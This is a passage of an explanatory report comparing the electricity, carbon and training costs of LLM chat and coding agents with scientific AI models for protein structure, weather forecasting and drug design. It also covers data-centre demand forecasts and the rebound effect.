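A small enough model run at home can still use less energy per answer than a chatbot. In the same tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the laptop used 0.13 Wh for a 255-token answer, counting only the processor and the GPU. That is under half the energy of a typical chat prompt. The saving disappears if the small model reasons at length. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models, because it reasons by default.

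### Can a language model replace a protein structure model?

General LLMs are a poor substitute for protein structure models because they learn mostly from ordinary text, not from laboratory structures. Language models can help predict structures when they are trained on protein sequences. ESMFold is built on one such model, but it also needs another network to produce the structure.

Even if an LLM could predict a protein's structure correctly, writing it out would use a lot of energy. A protein of 250 amino acids has roughly 2,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each needs three coordinates. At about four tokens per coordinate, the file would take about 24,000 tokens. At 3.7 joules per token, that is about 25 Wh, compared with 3 to 4 Wh for the fastest structure-prediction software.

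An LLM agent can instead call the structure model as a tool, and the energy of the two then adds up:

**agent energy = energy of the LLM calls + number of predictions × energy per prediction**

When an LLM agent runs structure prediction software, whether the LLM or the software uses more energy depends on how closely the LLM supervises the work. Couch's figure for one prompt to a coding agent is about 8 Wh. If the agent runs the fastest structure software once, the LLM accounts for about 70% of the total. With the original AlphaFold 2 software, which uses several hundred watt-hours per protein, the LLM's share is only 1 or 2%. If one prompt is enough for the agent to write a script that predicts 1,000 structures with the fastest software, the LLM adds 8 Wh to the 3,000 or 4,000 Wh used by the predictions. But if the agent spends 8 Wh inspecting each result, the LLM uses 8,000 Wh, at least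 twice as much as the predictions. The agent that reorganised MSAs for AlphaFold 3 worked this way, making 115 LLM calls per target.

Tools can also reduce the energy that the LLM itself needs. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) describes small LLMs that translated logic puzzles into code for Z3, a program that solves such problems exactly. This approach was more accurate than a large DeepSeek model and needed about 20% of its computing operations. Z3 used less than half a second of processor time per puzzle, which is negligible compared with the LLM's computation. The study counted operations, not electricity, so the energy saving could be larger or smaller.

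## What scientific models replace, and whether they save energy

A scientific model can use a lot of electricity and still save energy if it replaces a method that needs more. An AI weather forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one. In drug design, a learned model can use thousands of times less energy than the old method or hundreds of times more, depending on which old method it replaces. These models save energy only if people stop using the old methods, which are still in use in weather forecasting and structural biology.

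The payback formula for small text classifiers needs one more term here, because scientific models often learn from results that the old method produced:

**payback = (training energy + energy to produce the training data) ÷ (energy per use of the old method − energy per use of the new one)**

Suppose researchers run an energy-intensive simulation on 1,000 cases and train a model on the results. If training and running the model take hardly any energy, it must replace about 1,000 further simulations to save as much energy as the first 1,000 used.

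### Weather forecasting

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then repeats the process on its own predictions to forecast further ahead.

The European weather centre, ECMWF, has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as an operational service since February 2025. *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (ECMWF, 2025) reports that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. That comparison covers inference only.

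The centre's announcement gives no figures in kilowatt-hours, but published running times support the ratio. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one A100 GPU, which uses 17 Wh if the GPU draws 400 watts. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) cites 46 minutes for a 15-day run of the physics-based model on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each. If each computer draws 0.5 to 0.7 kilowatts, a ten-day forecast uses 16 to 23 kWh, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 times as much as AIFS. Including the power used by the rest of the GPU's server would about halve the ratio.

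An older estimate by Lannelongue and colleagues is higher, at 1,660 grams of CO2 equivalent per forecast day. At about 250 grams per kWh, typical of British electricity at the time, a ten-day forecast would use 66 kWh, including cooling. Their figure for the German Weather Service's model, ICON, is nearly eight times as high, so the saving also depends on which physics-based model a forecaster replaces.

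AIFS uses a grid with points about 30 km apart, while ECMWF's physics-based model uses points 9 km apart. On the coarser grid, a physics-based model would have about 11 times fewer points and could take longer time steps, so it would use perhaps 10 to 40 times less energy. The AI model would therefore use roughly 25 to 100 times less energy than a physics-based model on the same grid. But ECMWF reports that AIFS beats the finer physics-based model by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. For a user who needs only those forecasts, the factor of 1,000 is the right one.

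Some published ratios are far larger. *FourCastNet* (2022), a paper on an early AI weather model, reports ratios of 12,000 to 24,000, the lower one for a hypothetical version on a finer grid. The paper's test ran 25 forecasts at once on each GPU, whereas the AIFS timing covers a single forecast and includes reading and writing the data.

The comparison changes when training energy is included. The table gives the energy that four AI models use for a ten-day forecast and for training, and the number of physics-based forecasts, at 20 kWh each, that would use as much energy as the training. The AIFS figures assume 64 A100s running at 400 watts for a week, as in the 2024 version. Colfescu and colleagues calculated the others from published running times, and their figures for five-day forecasts are doubled here to cover ten days. All of the AI figures include only the energy used by the chips.

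| Model | Ten-day forecast | Training | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022) | 0.1 Wh | 37 kWh | 2 forecasts |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | 2.2 Wh | 2,900 kWh | 145 forecasts |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | 17 Wh | 4,300 kWh | 215 forecasts |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 0.8 Wh | 62,000 kWh | 3,100 forecasts |

At four forecasts a day, GraphCast takes about five weeks to save as much energy as its training used, AIFS takes under two months, and Pangu-Weather takes about two years. Over one year on that schedule, Pangu-Weather would use twice as much energy, including training, as the physics-based model. Keisler's model uses the least energy, but it was less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based forecast at five days, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were more accurate.

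Weather centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slightly different starting points that show the range of possible outcomes. An ensemble at ECMWF has 51 forecasts, so an AI ensemble makes up for its training energy much sooner, unless training it takes 51 times as much energy. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) estimates that training FourCastNet takes about as much energy as one ten-day ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts. Colfescu and colleagues also cite an estimate by Rieutord and others that a year of AI forecasting, including training, takes between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than physics-based forecasting. For AIFS replacing four single forecasts a day, the figures above give only about seven times less. None of these numbers is based on metered energy use, since Colfescu and colleagues found no weather system with a published measurement of its forecasting energy.

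### What AI forecasts still take from physics

Most leading AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with its physics-based model. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* calls ERA5 their default training data. In slides, Chantry (2023) puts the computing cost of ERA5 at $7.4 million and that of one physics-based forecast at $90. ERA5 therefore cost as much as about 82,000 forecasts, or 56 years of running four a day. It would be unfair to count all of that cost against AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, because many AI models share ERA5 and climate researchers use it too, but nobody could have trained these models so cheaply without it.

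AIFS also needs the physics-based system every day, because its forecasts start from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines some 60 million observations with an earlier short-range forecast. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when ECMWF changed the way it makes the analysis, errors in the older AIFS's temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%. The team had to train the model further on data from the new system. ECMWF (2026) says that upgrading the physics-based model will very probably require upgrading AIFS as well.

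Training therefore uses energy repeatedly, though a modest amount. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training process had fallen from a week to about three days. Even two training runs a year, each lasting a week, would use only as much energy as 430 physics-based forecasts, less than a third of a year's 1,460 single forecasts.

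ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble alongside its AI ensemble. Its announcement of the AI ensemble (ECMWF, 2025) describes the physics-based one as indispensable for high-resolution forecasts. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, reports a study in which AI models predicted record-breaking weather less well than physics-based ones. So far AIFS has added a little to the centre's electricity use, and the centre would get the thousandfold saving only on forecasts it stopped running with the physics-based model. Forecasting directly from observations, a research project at ECMWF that Pinnington (2026) describes in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, could remove the need for the physics-based analysis. Forecasters could still use up the electricity saving by running 1,000 times as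 many forecasts, a possibility that *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) raises.

Climate simulation has changed less. Colfescu and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the atmosphere component of the EC-Earth climate model with an AI model. The computing required fell by only about half, because the rest of the model, including the ocean, ran as before. The possible saving is also small compared with the footprint of LLMs. For the last completed round of international climate simulations, the eight institutions with complete data emitted 1,692 tonnes of CO2, about 1% of the estimated emissions from training Grok 4.

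### Binding calculations in drug design

Drug designers want to know how tightly a candidate molecule will bind to a protein. In one standard method, a computer simulates the protein, the molecule and the water around them, and gradually changes one candidate into another to find the difference in binding strength. The rules for how the atoms push and pull on one another are called a force field. Classical force fields use simple formulas, which work poorly where electrons shift, as they do around metal atoms. Correcting them with quantum mechanics improves accuracy but takes more computing.

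Niazi (2025), in *Quantum mechanics in drug design*, estimates 500 GPU-hours and 180 kWh for a classical calculation, and 2,000 GPU-hours and 720 kWh for a quantum-corrected one. The second figure equals about 2.4 million chat prompts. A learned force field is a neural network that imitates quantum calculations at a cost that Niazi describes as comparable to classical simulation. Training one takes 10,000 GPU-hours, or 3,600 kWh. If a binding calculation with the learned force field then uses 180 kWh, the payback is:

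3,600 ÷ (720 − 180) = 6.7 calculations

The learned force field would save energy from the seventh calculation onwards. All these energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by 0.36 kilowatts. Niazi also gives 4,200 GPU-hours as typical for a quantum-corrected calculation, and with that figure the savings would begin at the third calculation. The result depends more on the energy needed to run the learned force field, for which Niazi gives no figure. If it used twice as much energy as a classical one, it would need ten calculations to save energy, and if it used four times as much, it would never save any.

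The 3,600 kWh also leaves out the quantum calculations that supply the training data. ANI-2x, a learned force field for drug-like molecules, needed 9.6 million of them. *The Carbon Footprint of Bioinformatics* (Grealey, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2022) uses an average of 12 watts per processor core. If each quantum calculation took one hour on one core at that power, the data would take 115,000 kWh, and the energy break-even point would rise from seven calculations to about 220. A project could reach that number, since a single benchmark on kinases, a common class of drug target, involved 219. Newer designs need only 1,000 to 10,000 quantum calculations, which would leave the break-even point close to seven. But learned force fields become much less accurate on chemistry that is missing from their training data, so a project on unfamiliar molecules may need more energy for new data and training.

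A structure model such as Boltz-2, which predicts binding directly, could use far less energy than any of these simulations. If one prediction takes 7 to 20 Wh, as a run of AlphaFold 3's network does for a protein of moderate length, a classical binding calculation uses at least 9,000 times as much.

The same model would use more energy than docking, the quick method drug designers use to screen large numbers of molecules by fitting each one into the protein and scoring the fit. Grealey and colleagues estimate that docking a million molecules emits 13 to 514 kg of CO2 equivalent, depending on the program, which corresponds to 27 to 1,080 kWh. A million predictions at 7 to 20 Wh each would take 7,000 to 20,000 kWh, between 6 and 700 times as much. Docking is much less accurate, with typical errors of 2.5 to 3.5 kilocalories per mole in Niazi's review, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for classical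 binding calculations. A more accurate screen could therefore still save energy later by sending fewer poor candidates to simulation or the laboratory.

### Crystals, catalysts and transistors

The clearest saving, after counting the computation used to produce training data, comes from research on organic crystals. *Balancing computational chemistry's potential with its environmental impact* (Schilter, Schwaller and Laino, 2024) describes a learned model by Wengert and colleagues that predicts how molecules pack together. Direct quantum calculations for 10,000 molecules would have taken 30 million CPU-hours. The learned model took 80,000, or 375 times fewer, including its training and the quantum calculations used to train it.

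Schilter and colleagues estimate that this would save about 40 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. At 12 watts per core and the US average carbon intensity, the saving would be nearer 150 tonnes. Both figures compare the learned model with a calculation that nobody had run. A research group with 80,000 CPU-hours would have studied fewer molecules or used a cruder method, so the model mostly let it do more research for the same energy.

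The Open Catalyst Project used much more energy to produce its data. It ran about 1.2 million calculations of how strongly molecules such as CO2 stick to the surfaces of possible catalysts, which took 200 million CPU-hours. At 12 watts per core, that is 2,400 MWh, nearly twice the 1,287 MWh of GPT-3's final training run. The project's developers say they used only renewable electricity, which would make the emissions far lower. Models trained on this data must together replace about 1.2 million more such calculations before they save energy. Many groups use the data to develop models, which makes this easier to achieve.

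Leaving out the simulations used to produce training data can make a model's emissions look thousands of times lower than they are. In *A machine learning approach to model the impact of line edge roughness*, García-Loureiro, Seoane and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict how rough edges affect a transistor's performance. They report 0.18 grams of CO2 for the study using the network, compared with up to 2.6 kg for simulating a single device. But for each of two transistor sizes, they trained the network on 4,000 simulated devices, and running that many simulations would emit up to 10 tonnes. They found that a network already trained on one size needed only a tenth of the data for the other. The new network would still have to replace about 400 simulations to offset the emissions from its own training data, in addition to the 4,000 simulations used to train the first network.

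### When narrow models become wasteful

Narrow models can also grow until extra energy improves them little. In *The carbon footprint of artificial intelligence in materials science* (2023), Korolev and Mitrofanov retrained leading network designs from 2016 to 2022 on one task, predicting how much CO2 a porous crystal can capture and release. They trained each design on the type of GPU that researchers commonly used at the time. The average error fell by 28% over those years, while the carbon footprint of training rose about 150-fold.

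A 150-fold increase is a little over seven doublings, so each doubling of the footprint cut the error by about 4%. The drop was larger for physics-based climate models. Colfescu and colleagues find that across 159 of them since 1995, the error fell by 13.5% for each doubling of computing, although part of that came from better science. The two kinds of error aren't equivalent, but in both fields the last improvements in accuracy took the most resources.

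The percentages don't measure total emissions, which are often very small. Kuenneth and Ramprasad (2023) trained polyBERT, a language model, on the chemical formulas of 80 million hypothetical polymers and estimate that this emitted 12.6 kg of CO2 equivalent. AlphaFold 2's final training run emitted about 300 times as much. A 150-fold increase from a few grams would be trivial, and a 28% smaller error might spare a laboratory from making and testing useless materials. Such increases would become a problem if training runs for materials models approached the scale of LLM training, or if many groups retrained large models for small gains.

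### Laboratory work on protein structures

AlphaFold's predictions could substitute for two laboratory methods. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of a protein and fire X-rays at them, often at a particle accelerator. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein and combine electron-microscope images of many copies. Both methods need large machines and months of laboratory work.

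Grealey and colleagues cite an estimate that powering the equipment of a typical life-science laboratory of 7 to 10 people emits more than 20 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. If such a laboratory determined five structures a year, each would account for four tonnes, and at twenty a year, one tonne. Using shared machines such as accelerators would add to that. A prediction with the fastest software emits one to two grams on electricity that emits 400 grams per kWh, and one with the original AlphaFold 2 software emits 140 to 270 grams. If a single prediction made one four-tonne experiment unnecessary, it would offset the 3.92 tonnes emitted by AlphaFold 2's final training run.

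The evidence doesn't show that predictions have replaced experiments on a large scale. The NBER digest describes a steady rate of new experimental structures after AlphaFold 2, so the number of successful experiments hasn't fallen much, though each one may now take less work. Predictions can also lead to new experiments, as when a protein designer has the most promising computed designs made and tested.

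Laboratories took decades to determine about 100,000 protein structures and would never have determined the 200 million in the AlphaFold database. Without the predictions, nearly all of those proteins would have no known structure. Multiplying the number of predictions by the footprint of an experiment would therefore greatly overstate the avoided emissions, giving 200 million tonnes at one tonne per structure.

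### Compared with other computing in biology

Biologists already used large amounts of computing before AlphaFold. Grealey and colleagues estimated the footprint of common tasks from published running times, assuming fully used processors, a PUE of 1.67 and the global average carbon intensity of 475 grams per kWh. The figures in the energy column are their emissions estimates divided by that carbon intensity. The ranges reflect different programs for the same task, except in the last row, which covers two separate studies.

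| Task | Emissions (kg CO2e) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 10 million pairs of RNA fragments to the human genome | 0.005–0.98 | 0.01–2 |
| Searching the DNA of 500,000 people for links to one trait | 4.7–17 | 10–36 |
| Assembling one human genome from fragments | 11–15 | 23–32 |
| Simulating a virus of a million atoms for 100 nanoseconds | 18–95 | 38–200 |
| Docking a million molecules | 13–514 | 27–1,080 |
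| Working out evolutionary trees in a large study | 3,565–4,372 | 7,500–9,200 |

Assembling one human genome takes as much energy as predicting 7,000 or more protein structures with the fastest software, or roughly 50 with the original version. Each of the two evolutionary studies used about as much electricity as the final training run of AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold was therefore an ordinary large computing project for its field, except that other scientists could go on using the result.

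Choosing a better conventional program can save as much as switching to AI. The most and least efficient docking programs in the table differ 40-fold, and upgrading one program for finding genetic links cut its footprint by 73%. A faster chip doesn't always cut emissions. Schilter and colleagues cite a result from the same study in which a GPU ran a model of the spread of Ebola six times as fast as ordinary processors but emitted 84% more carbon.

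## Total use: how many structures, how many prompts

In total, LLMs use far more electricity than protein structure models. With recent software, predicting structures for 350 million proteins would take roughly 1 to 4 GWh, and it only has to be done once. Chatting with LLMs probably uses that much electricity every few days, and chat accounts for under 1% of AI's electricity use. These totals exclude training unless stated otherwise.

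### Predicting whole databases of proteins

Didi and colleagues estimate how long it would take to repeat the work behind the AlphaFold database. Its makers attempted about 350 million sequences, of which a little over 200 million are in the public version. ColabFold with a GPU search takes 44.66 seconds per protein, so the arithmetic is:

350 million × 44.66 seconds = 15.6 billion seconds, or about 500 years on one GPU

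With 500 GPUs, the job would take one year but use the same energy. It needs 15.6 billion GPU-seconds, or 4.3 million GPU-hours. If a GPU and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, that comes to 4.3 GWh. The fastest software takes 15.93 seconds per protein, which would reduce the total to 1.5 GWh. At 0.6 kilowatts, the low end of the plausible range, the job would use 2.6 GWh, or 0.9 GWh with the fastest software.

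A bulk run would probably use less energy per protein than these timings suggest, because it spreads the start-up work over many proteins. Google DeepMind also used its own hardware and software for the database, so its actual energy use could be quite different. The original AlphaFold 2 software uses 340 to 670 Wh per protein, so it would need 120 to 235 GWh for the same job, at least twice the energy of GPT-4's final training run.

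The largest collection of predicted structures is now the ESM Atlas, which Biohub released in May 2026. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, it contains 1.1 billion structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database and some 300 million more than an earlier version of the atlas. If ESMFold2 uses as little energy as the first ESMFold, about 0.3 to 0.5 Wh for a protein of 256 amino acids, the atlas took 0.3 to 0.6 GWh. If it uses as much as AlphaFold 2's network, the atlas took 1.4 to 2.4 GWh. In either case, the atlas may have taken less energy than the much smaller AlphaFold database, because ESMFold2 can work without a database search.

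The structures in the atlas may also be less useful on average. Most of the proteins come from genetic material collected from places such as soil and seawater. The computational biologist Martin Steinegger told Scientific American that the first ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual proteins from such samples, and that he wants to know how well ESMFold2 does on them.

### Pairs of proteins

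Most proteins work by attaching to other proteins, so researchers may also want predictions for pairs. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Testing one protein from each gene against itself and all the others would take about 200 million predictions, roughly the number of structures in the AlphaFold database. If each pair has 512 amino acids in total, AlphaFold 2's network needs 4 to 7 Wh per pair, or 0.8 to 1.4 GWh for all the pairs.

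NVIDIA and its partners have started adding protein complexes to the AlphaFold database. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale* describes how they reduced the computation. For complexes of two different proteins, they considered only pairs from the same organism for which STRING, a database of protein interactions, had evidence of physical contact. They also used one version of the trained model instead of five. NVIDIA gives neither the number of predictions nor the GPU time. The partners publish only the high-confidence structures, so some of the energy went into predictions that nobody outside the project will use.

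Drug screening could take more energy than either database. At 7 to 20 Wh per prediction, using a structure model to test a billion candidate molecules against a single protein would take 7 to 20 GWh.

### Chat prompts and agents

Estimates for LLMs are less certain because companies rarely publish how many prompts they handle. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics, notes that no comprehensive figures exist on how often and how intensively people use AI. OpenAI told the news site Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A round figure of one billion makes the arithmetic easy to scale:

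1 billion prompts × 0.3 Wh = 300 million Wh, or 0.3 GWh a day

At that rate, two weeks of chat uses as much electricity as predicting 350 million protein structures with ColabFold, and five days uses as much as predicting them with the fastest software. Scientists using the fastest software would have to predict almost 70 million structures every day to use as much electricity as chat.

Chat probably uses more energy than this. At OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day and the Microsoft researchers' fleet-wide average of 0.73 Wh per prompt, it would use 1.8 GWh a day.

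Coding agents may already use more energy than chat, even though far fewer people use them. On a median working day, Couch's agents used an estimated 1,300 Wh. One million people working as he does would use 1.3 GWh a day, more than four times the figure for a billion chat prompts. The number of people who work this way is unknown.

The largest AI data centres have far more capacity than any of these jobs needs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, which xAI built, was the largest in operation, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The table shows how long each job would take if it used all of that power.

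| Job | Energy | Time at Colossus 2's full power |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million proteins, ColabFold | 4.3 GWh | 4.5 hours |
| 350 million proteins, fastest software | 1.5 GWh | 1.6 hours |
| ESM Atlas, 1.1 billion proteins | 0.3–2.4 GWh | 20 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| One billion drug molecules against one protein | 7–20 GWh | 7 to 21 hours |
| One day of chat, 1 billion prompts at 0.3 Wh | 0.3 GWh | 19 minutes |
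| One day of chat, 2.5 billion prompts at 0.73 Wh | 1.8 GWh | 1.9 hours |
| One working day, 1 million heavy agent users | 1.3 GWh | 1.4 hours |
| GPT-4, final training run | 50 GWh | 2.2 days |
| Grok 4, final training run | 310 GWh | 14 days |

Training accounts for a large share of the energy LLMs use. A year of chat at one billion prompts a day uses about 110 GWh, a third of what Grok 4's final training run used. One data centre the size of Colossus 2 could handle the world's ordinary chat several times over. Companies are building many more because they also want to train new models, run experiments, and offer services such as agents and video generation, which use far more energy per request.

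### Electricity used by data centres

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. One TWh is 1,000 GWh. Most of that electricity was not used for LLMs, because data centres also run email, streaming, online shops and company databases. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in the same year.

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its November World Energy Outlook put the figure at about 1,000 TWh, double the current level (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

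Forecasts for the United States vary more. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates electricity use from the equipment that companies are expected to buy. Its main estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, bases its forecast on building projects instead. It gives 9% if most of the centres now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. It gives 13% if all those under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning are running. The top of its range is 17%. Data centres use 4 to 5% of US electricity today.

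| Forecast for 2030 | Area | Electricity | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 950 TWh | about 3% |
| IEA, November 2026 | World | about 1,000 TWh | – |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 649 TWh | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | United States | – | 9–17% |

The world and US figures do not fit together well. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a Brookings Institution background paper by Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), cites earlier IEA figures that put global data-centre consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024. The United States accounted for 45% of that, and its consumption was projected to grow by 130% by 2030. This implies about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, two thirds of the Berkeley estimate. If the Berkeley estimate and the IEA's world total for 2030 were both right, the United States would use about two thirds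 of all data-centre electricity that year.

Forecasts given in gigawatts are easy to misread. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centres to need about 118 GW by 2030. Drawing that much power all year would use 1,030 TWh, more than the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide. If 118 GW is peak demand and the centres average 63% of it, their annual use matches the Berkeley estimate.

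Past forecasts have been both too low and too high. EPRI's latest range for 2030 is about 60% higher than its previous one, but Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres could use close to 1,050 TWh by 2026, about twice what the IEA now reports.

### How much of it could be scientific models

Measuring AI's share of the total is harder, because many data centres run AI alongside other work. ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026) cites an EPRI estimate that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of data-centre electricity. If that share holds worldwide, AI used 73 to 121 TWh in 2025. Counting all the electricity used by AI-focused data centres gives a higher figure. The IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA*, a news brief on the IEA's report, puts the 2030 figure at about 465 TWh. That implies about 155 TWh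 in 2025, roughly a third of the data-centre total.

Chat is a small part of either figure. It uses 0.1 to 0.7 TWh a year, less than 1% of AI's electricity use. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

The known scientific jobs are smaller still. Predicting all the structures in the AlphaFold database and the ESM Atlas would take at most about 7 GWh with recent software, and training the largest ESMC model may have taken another 1 GWh. Running a 51-member ensemble of AIFS weather forecasts four times a day would use about 1,300 kWh a year, counting only the chips. The total is less than 10 GWh, or about 0.01% of the electricity AI uses in one year.

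These are only the jobs that researchers have described publicly. Drug companies don't publish how many structures they predict, and there are many scientific models outside biology and weather. To use 1 TWh a year, about 1% of AI's electricity use, scientific models would have to do the equivalent of predicting the 350 million proteins 230 times a year with ColabFold. Drug screening could get there sooner, with 50 to 140 screens of a billion molecules each. A 1% share is possible, but it would take far more computing than anyone has reported.

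No one publishes the actual split between LLMs and scientific models. The white paper *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that providers don't separate AI from general cloud computing. Tanner and colleagues find that companies face few, if any, requirements to disclose their AI's energy use in a consistent form. International standards for measuring data-centre efficiency don't distinguish AI from other work, although the engineering body IEEE is developing one that will.

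New rules may also fail to show how energy use is split between LLMs and narrow scientific models. Legal analysts cited by Tanner and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to report known or estimated energy use. That obligation would cover LLMs but not narrow models such as AlphaFold, because they are not general-purpose.

### The rebound effect

Energy per use has been falling quickly while total energy use has been rising. One explanation is the rebound effect, in which people use something more because it has become cheaper or more efficient. The extra use can cancel some or all of the energy saved. When it exceeds the saving, the effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

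The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Over the past year, the main model providers reported three times as many active users. If people had kept using the models in the same way, a tenfold fall in energy per task would have cut the electricity for answering prompts by 70%, even with three times as many users. Instead, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Heavier use per person, more demanding tasks and the training of new models must account for the difference.

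The size of a rebound is the share of the expected saving that growth in use cancels:

**rebound = (actual energy − energy if use had not grown) ÷ (old energy − energy if use had not grown)**

Suppose AI used 100 units of energy at the start of the year. With a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency and no growth in use, it would have needed 10. It actually used 150, so the rebound is (150 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 156%.

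That figure is an upper limit because it treats all the growth as a result of better efficiency. Some of it would have happened anyway, as models became more capable and companies put AI into products that people already used. Tanner and colleagues note that the workload of all data centres nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 while their electricity use stayed roughly flat. The same formula gives 100% for that period, even though much of the growth came from more people using online services. Better efficiency can hold total energy use steady when use grows at about the same pace, as it did in those years, but this has not happened with AI.

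Agents are the clearest sign of a rebound. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that low cost per query has made new uses affordable, including coding assistants, automated video generation and groups of agents that handle customer support. Couch's average agent prompt uses about 8 Wh, roughly as much electricity as the median Gemini prompt did in May 2024. Developers can now afford to use dozens of model calls for one request, and for these users the extra calls have cancelled out all the energy savings since then.

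Protein prediction has followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. With the original AlphaFold 2 software, 4.3 GWh would have been enough for only 6 to 13 million structures. ColabFold could produce 350 million with the same energy. Didi and colleagues present their faster software as a way to get more structures for training models that design new proteins, and NVIDIA credits its accelerated software with making the predictions of complexes possible. Both have a commercial interest in these claims. Still, building the same database with the original software would have taken 120 GWh or more, which would have been hard to justify.

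The use of structure prediction for single proteins can grow only so far. The ESM Atlas covers 6.8 billion sequences, of which 1.1 billion have predicted structures. Predicting the other 5.7 billion at the first ESMFold's energy per protein would take only 1.7 to 2.9 GWh. Biologists will keep finding new sequences, but nobody needs to predict the same natural protein every day, whereas people send new prompts all the time. Combinations of proteins and drug molecules have no such limit, so more efficient software could increase total use most there.

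## From electricity to carbon, water and hardware

The CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour depends on how the electricity is generated. A protein prediction emits nearly 90 times as much CO2 on a coal-heavy grid as on a hydroelectric one. That difference can determine whether a chat answer or a protein structure emits more per use. It is too small to offset the gaps in training and total use, where LLMs use thousands of times as much electricity as AlphaFold.

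### One prediction on two grids

Dams, wind turbines, solar panels and nuclear reactors emit very little greenhouse gas per kWh, gas plants much more, and coal plants the most. Montréal's grid runs mostly on hydroelectricity and emits about 10 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the figure used in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, 2026). Grealey and colleagues use 880 grams for Australia, a value from when coal supplied most of the country's electricity. The table applies both figures to single uses, excluding training.

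| One use | Energy | Montréal | Coal-heavy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, fastest software | 4 Wh | 0.04 g | 3.5 g |
| Protein structure, original AlphaFold 2 software | 500 Wh | 5 g | 440 g |
| Short chat answer | 0.3 Wh | 0.003 g | 0.26 g |

A chat answer uses less electricity than a protein prediction, but a chat answer on the coal-heavy grid emits over six times as much carbon as a prediction run with the fastest software in Montréal. The choice of software matters about as much as the location, since the original AlphaFold 2 software in Montréal emits more than the fastest software on the coal-heavy grid.

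The carbon emissions of training also depend on the electricity supply. Lucie 7B, an open French LLM, was trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Figures for the machine in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) imply that the run used about 520 MWh, 58 times as much as AlphaFold 2's final run. French electricity emitted only 21.7 grams per kWh in 2024, so the run's electricity emitted about 11 tonnes, less than three times the 3.92 tonnes usually given for AlphaFold 2. At the 2020 US average, the same electricity use would have emitted about 220 tonnes.

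Users of commercial LLMs rarely know which data centre processes their requests. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, calculates that emissions from the same use vary ninefold depending on the region where the model runs and twelvefold depending on the class of model.

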